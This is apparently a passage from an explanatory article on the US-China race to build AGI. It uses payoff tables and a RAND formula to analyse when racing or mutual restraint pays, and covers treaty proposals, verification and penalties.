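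The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative US think tank, objected that a moratorium would give China "an enormous advantage". It cited Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion. Wu presented the plan in September, a month before the statement, and not shortly after it as Roussel and colleagues say, so it was not a Chinese response to the proposal. The objection is strong against an American pause that China doesn't join, but much weaker against a limit that both countries accept and can check.

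MIRI favours a treaty and published a draft in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The cap is the easiest part to verify, and the research ban would be far harder because a few people could do banned research on ordinary computers, which chip records do not cover.

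In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace instead of a ban. A slower pace is difficult to verify unless governments define it in measurable terms. They could, for example, cap the size of the largest training run and raise the cap by a fixed amount each year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a less restrictive option, which would require safety tests and monitoring of dangerous abilities without limiting capabilities. Judging by the 2023 CLAI poll, this option would also meet less resistance in China than a pause.

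Beijing's published position is closer to such rules than to a slowdown. Xi has called for human control of AI, but even the *Qiushi* article of November 2026 did not propose a slowdown, which Trump does not want either. Beijing is not known to have officially accepted a cap on training or foreign inspection of Chinese data centres.

An equal limit would also affect the two countries differently. American companies have far more computing power, so they would reach the limit first, while Chinese companies could continue to catch up. American negotiators might therefore see the limit as a Chinese gain, and Chinese negotiators might see inspections as a concession made in exchange for a limit that mostly restrains American companies.

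Any agreement would need a penalty for breaking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions but admit there are few concrete proposals. The United States has already restricted chip exports to China and blacklisted Chinese laboratories, so it has fewer threats left. It could offer to relax those controls in return for verified limits, although officials who adopted the controls for military reasons would probably resist.

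### When racing is the best choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to examine whether it is in a country's own interest to race, meaning to put speed before other goals in order to build AGI first. The tables below apply their numbers to the United States and China. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. Only how the payoffs rank matters, not their exact size.

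In the situation that supporters of racing describe, each country does better by racing whatever the other does:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back won't last here unless a penalty changes the payoffs, because each country gains by breaking it.

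Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the real situation looks more like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is now the best choice only if the other country races. If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by also holding back and only 3 by racing. In this trust dilemma, both countries want to hold back, but each needs to be confident that the other will.

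They change three beliefs to get from one table to the other. The first change is to assume that a race makes catastrophe more likely, which lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests also lose much of their value if a developer won't stop when a model fails. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them. That may be true of technical problems, but faster AI does much less to speed up legislation or an agreement between governments. This change alone does not end the prisoner's dilemma, because a country still gets more by racing alone (4) than by joint restraint (3).

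The payoff for racing alone then falls from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. A small lead might not be enough, and the loser could steal or distil the winner's model, or sabotage its data centres. Finally, the payoff for joint restraint rises from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers further and could lower the risk of war.

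The last change is the weakest part of the argument because it assumes that cooperation works, which American and Chinese officials doubt. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may not have needed it. They applied the added danger only when both countries race, although one reckless developer could also cause a catastrophe. If they had also lowered the payoff for racing alone to reflect this, joint restraint would have had the higher payoff, at 3.

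They also discuss deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This could allow more time for safety work, but they leave open whether it is wise, because a country that could not get past the other's cyber defences might use missiles instead.

### How risk and timelines change the answer

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, cite *Against racing to AGI* and put the same choice into a formula. Let A be the value of developing AGI first, B the value of coming second, and c the cost to both countries of the extra danger if either of them races. If only one country races, the cautious one still has a chance x of coming first, which is less than half. Racing is the best choice whatever the other country does if

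(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by racing alone, before counting the danger. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain is 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. If both countries estimate that the danger lowers the payoff from racing alone by 1, each expects 7 from racing alone and 6 from joint restraint, so it races. If they instead estimate that the danger lowers it by 3, racing alone brings only 5, and holding back is better as long as the other country does the same.

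If the other country is already racing, c makes no difference in this model, because both countries face the danger anyway, so racing is always the better response. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a country may choose to pause even while its rival races, if it considers a loss of control bad enough. That makes sense only if one country's caution makes a catastrophe less likely, for example because the cautious country might still finish first.

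Timelines matter because countries also profit from AI before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given period. C is what a country earns in that period if both hold back, and F is what it earns if it races alone. Joint restraint is then stable if

(1 − p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < p × (C − F)

They list a distant AGI among the conditions that make cooperation easier. By their formula, this is true only if caution has a higher payoff than racing in the meantime. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the danger is counted as a loss of 3, and that a country racing alone earns 0.5 more per period from better products. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each period, the left side is −0.5 and the right side is −0.25, so both countries hold back. If the chance is only 10%, the left side is −0.1 and the right side is −0.45, so racing is the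 better choice because the danger is too remote to outweigh the profits. A Chinese official who thinks AGI is decades away may therefore see no reason to race for it and still refuse a limit that costs Chinese companies money.

Each country can also base its decisions on what the other has done. Abraham and colleagues consider a threat to race forever after a single breach. If AGI is far enough off, this threat can keep both countries cautious as long as they gain more from joint restraint than from a permanent race. But a government can punish only breaches it detects, so the threat depends on verification.

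### Close rivals and different beliefs

Countries are most likely to race when they are almost level, according to Roussel and colleagues, because a little less caution could then decide who wins. When the gap is wider, the leader may feel safe enough to pause, while the country behind takes risks to catch up. Pausing is also easier if the winner would gain less or if countries doubt that superintelligence is possible. Chinese models are now close behind American ones, so by this reasoning the two countries are near the most dangerous position.

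The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its assumptions favour a pause. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. They base the 15% partly on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities of disaster, so the 15% is a judgement.

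*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a different game, in which two players who both develop AI unsafely earn more per round (2 each) than two who both develop it safely (1 each). Without a lasting danger there would be no dilemma, but unsafe choices add to a player's risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who always choose safety expect 59 points each, and two who never do expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Safety is therefore better for both once the risk of ruin exceeds about 13%. Players who fell behind behaved less safely, which fits Roussel and colleagues' description of the weaker country.

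Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American policy could provoke it into starting. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, and Leonard Dung also worked on the Roussel paper, so these works are not independent. In the RAND model, racing is always the best response to a rival that races, which supports the warning about provocation.

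Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, but American and Chinese officials clearly do not. Suppose that Washington rates the danger at 1 and Beijing rates it at 3. Washington then races no matter what Beijing does. Beijing would prefer that both hold back, but once Washington races, Beijing's payoff is 3 if it races and only 1 if it holds back, so it races too. The same happens if the two governments swap places. Convincing only one of them that the danger is serious is therefore not enough to prevent a race.
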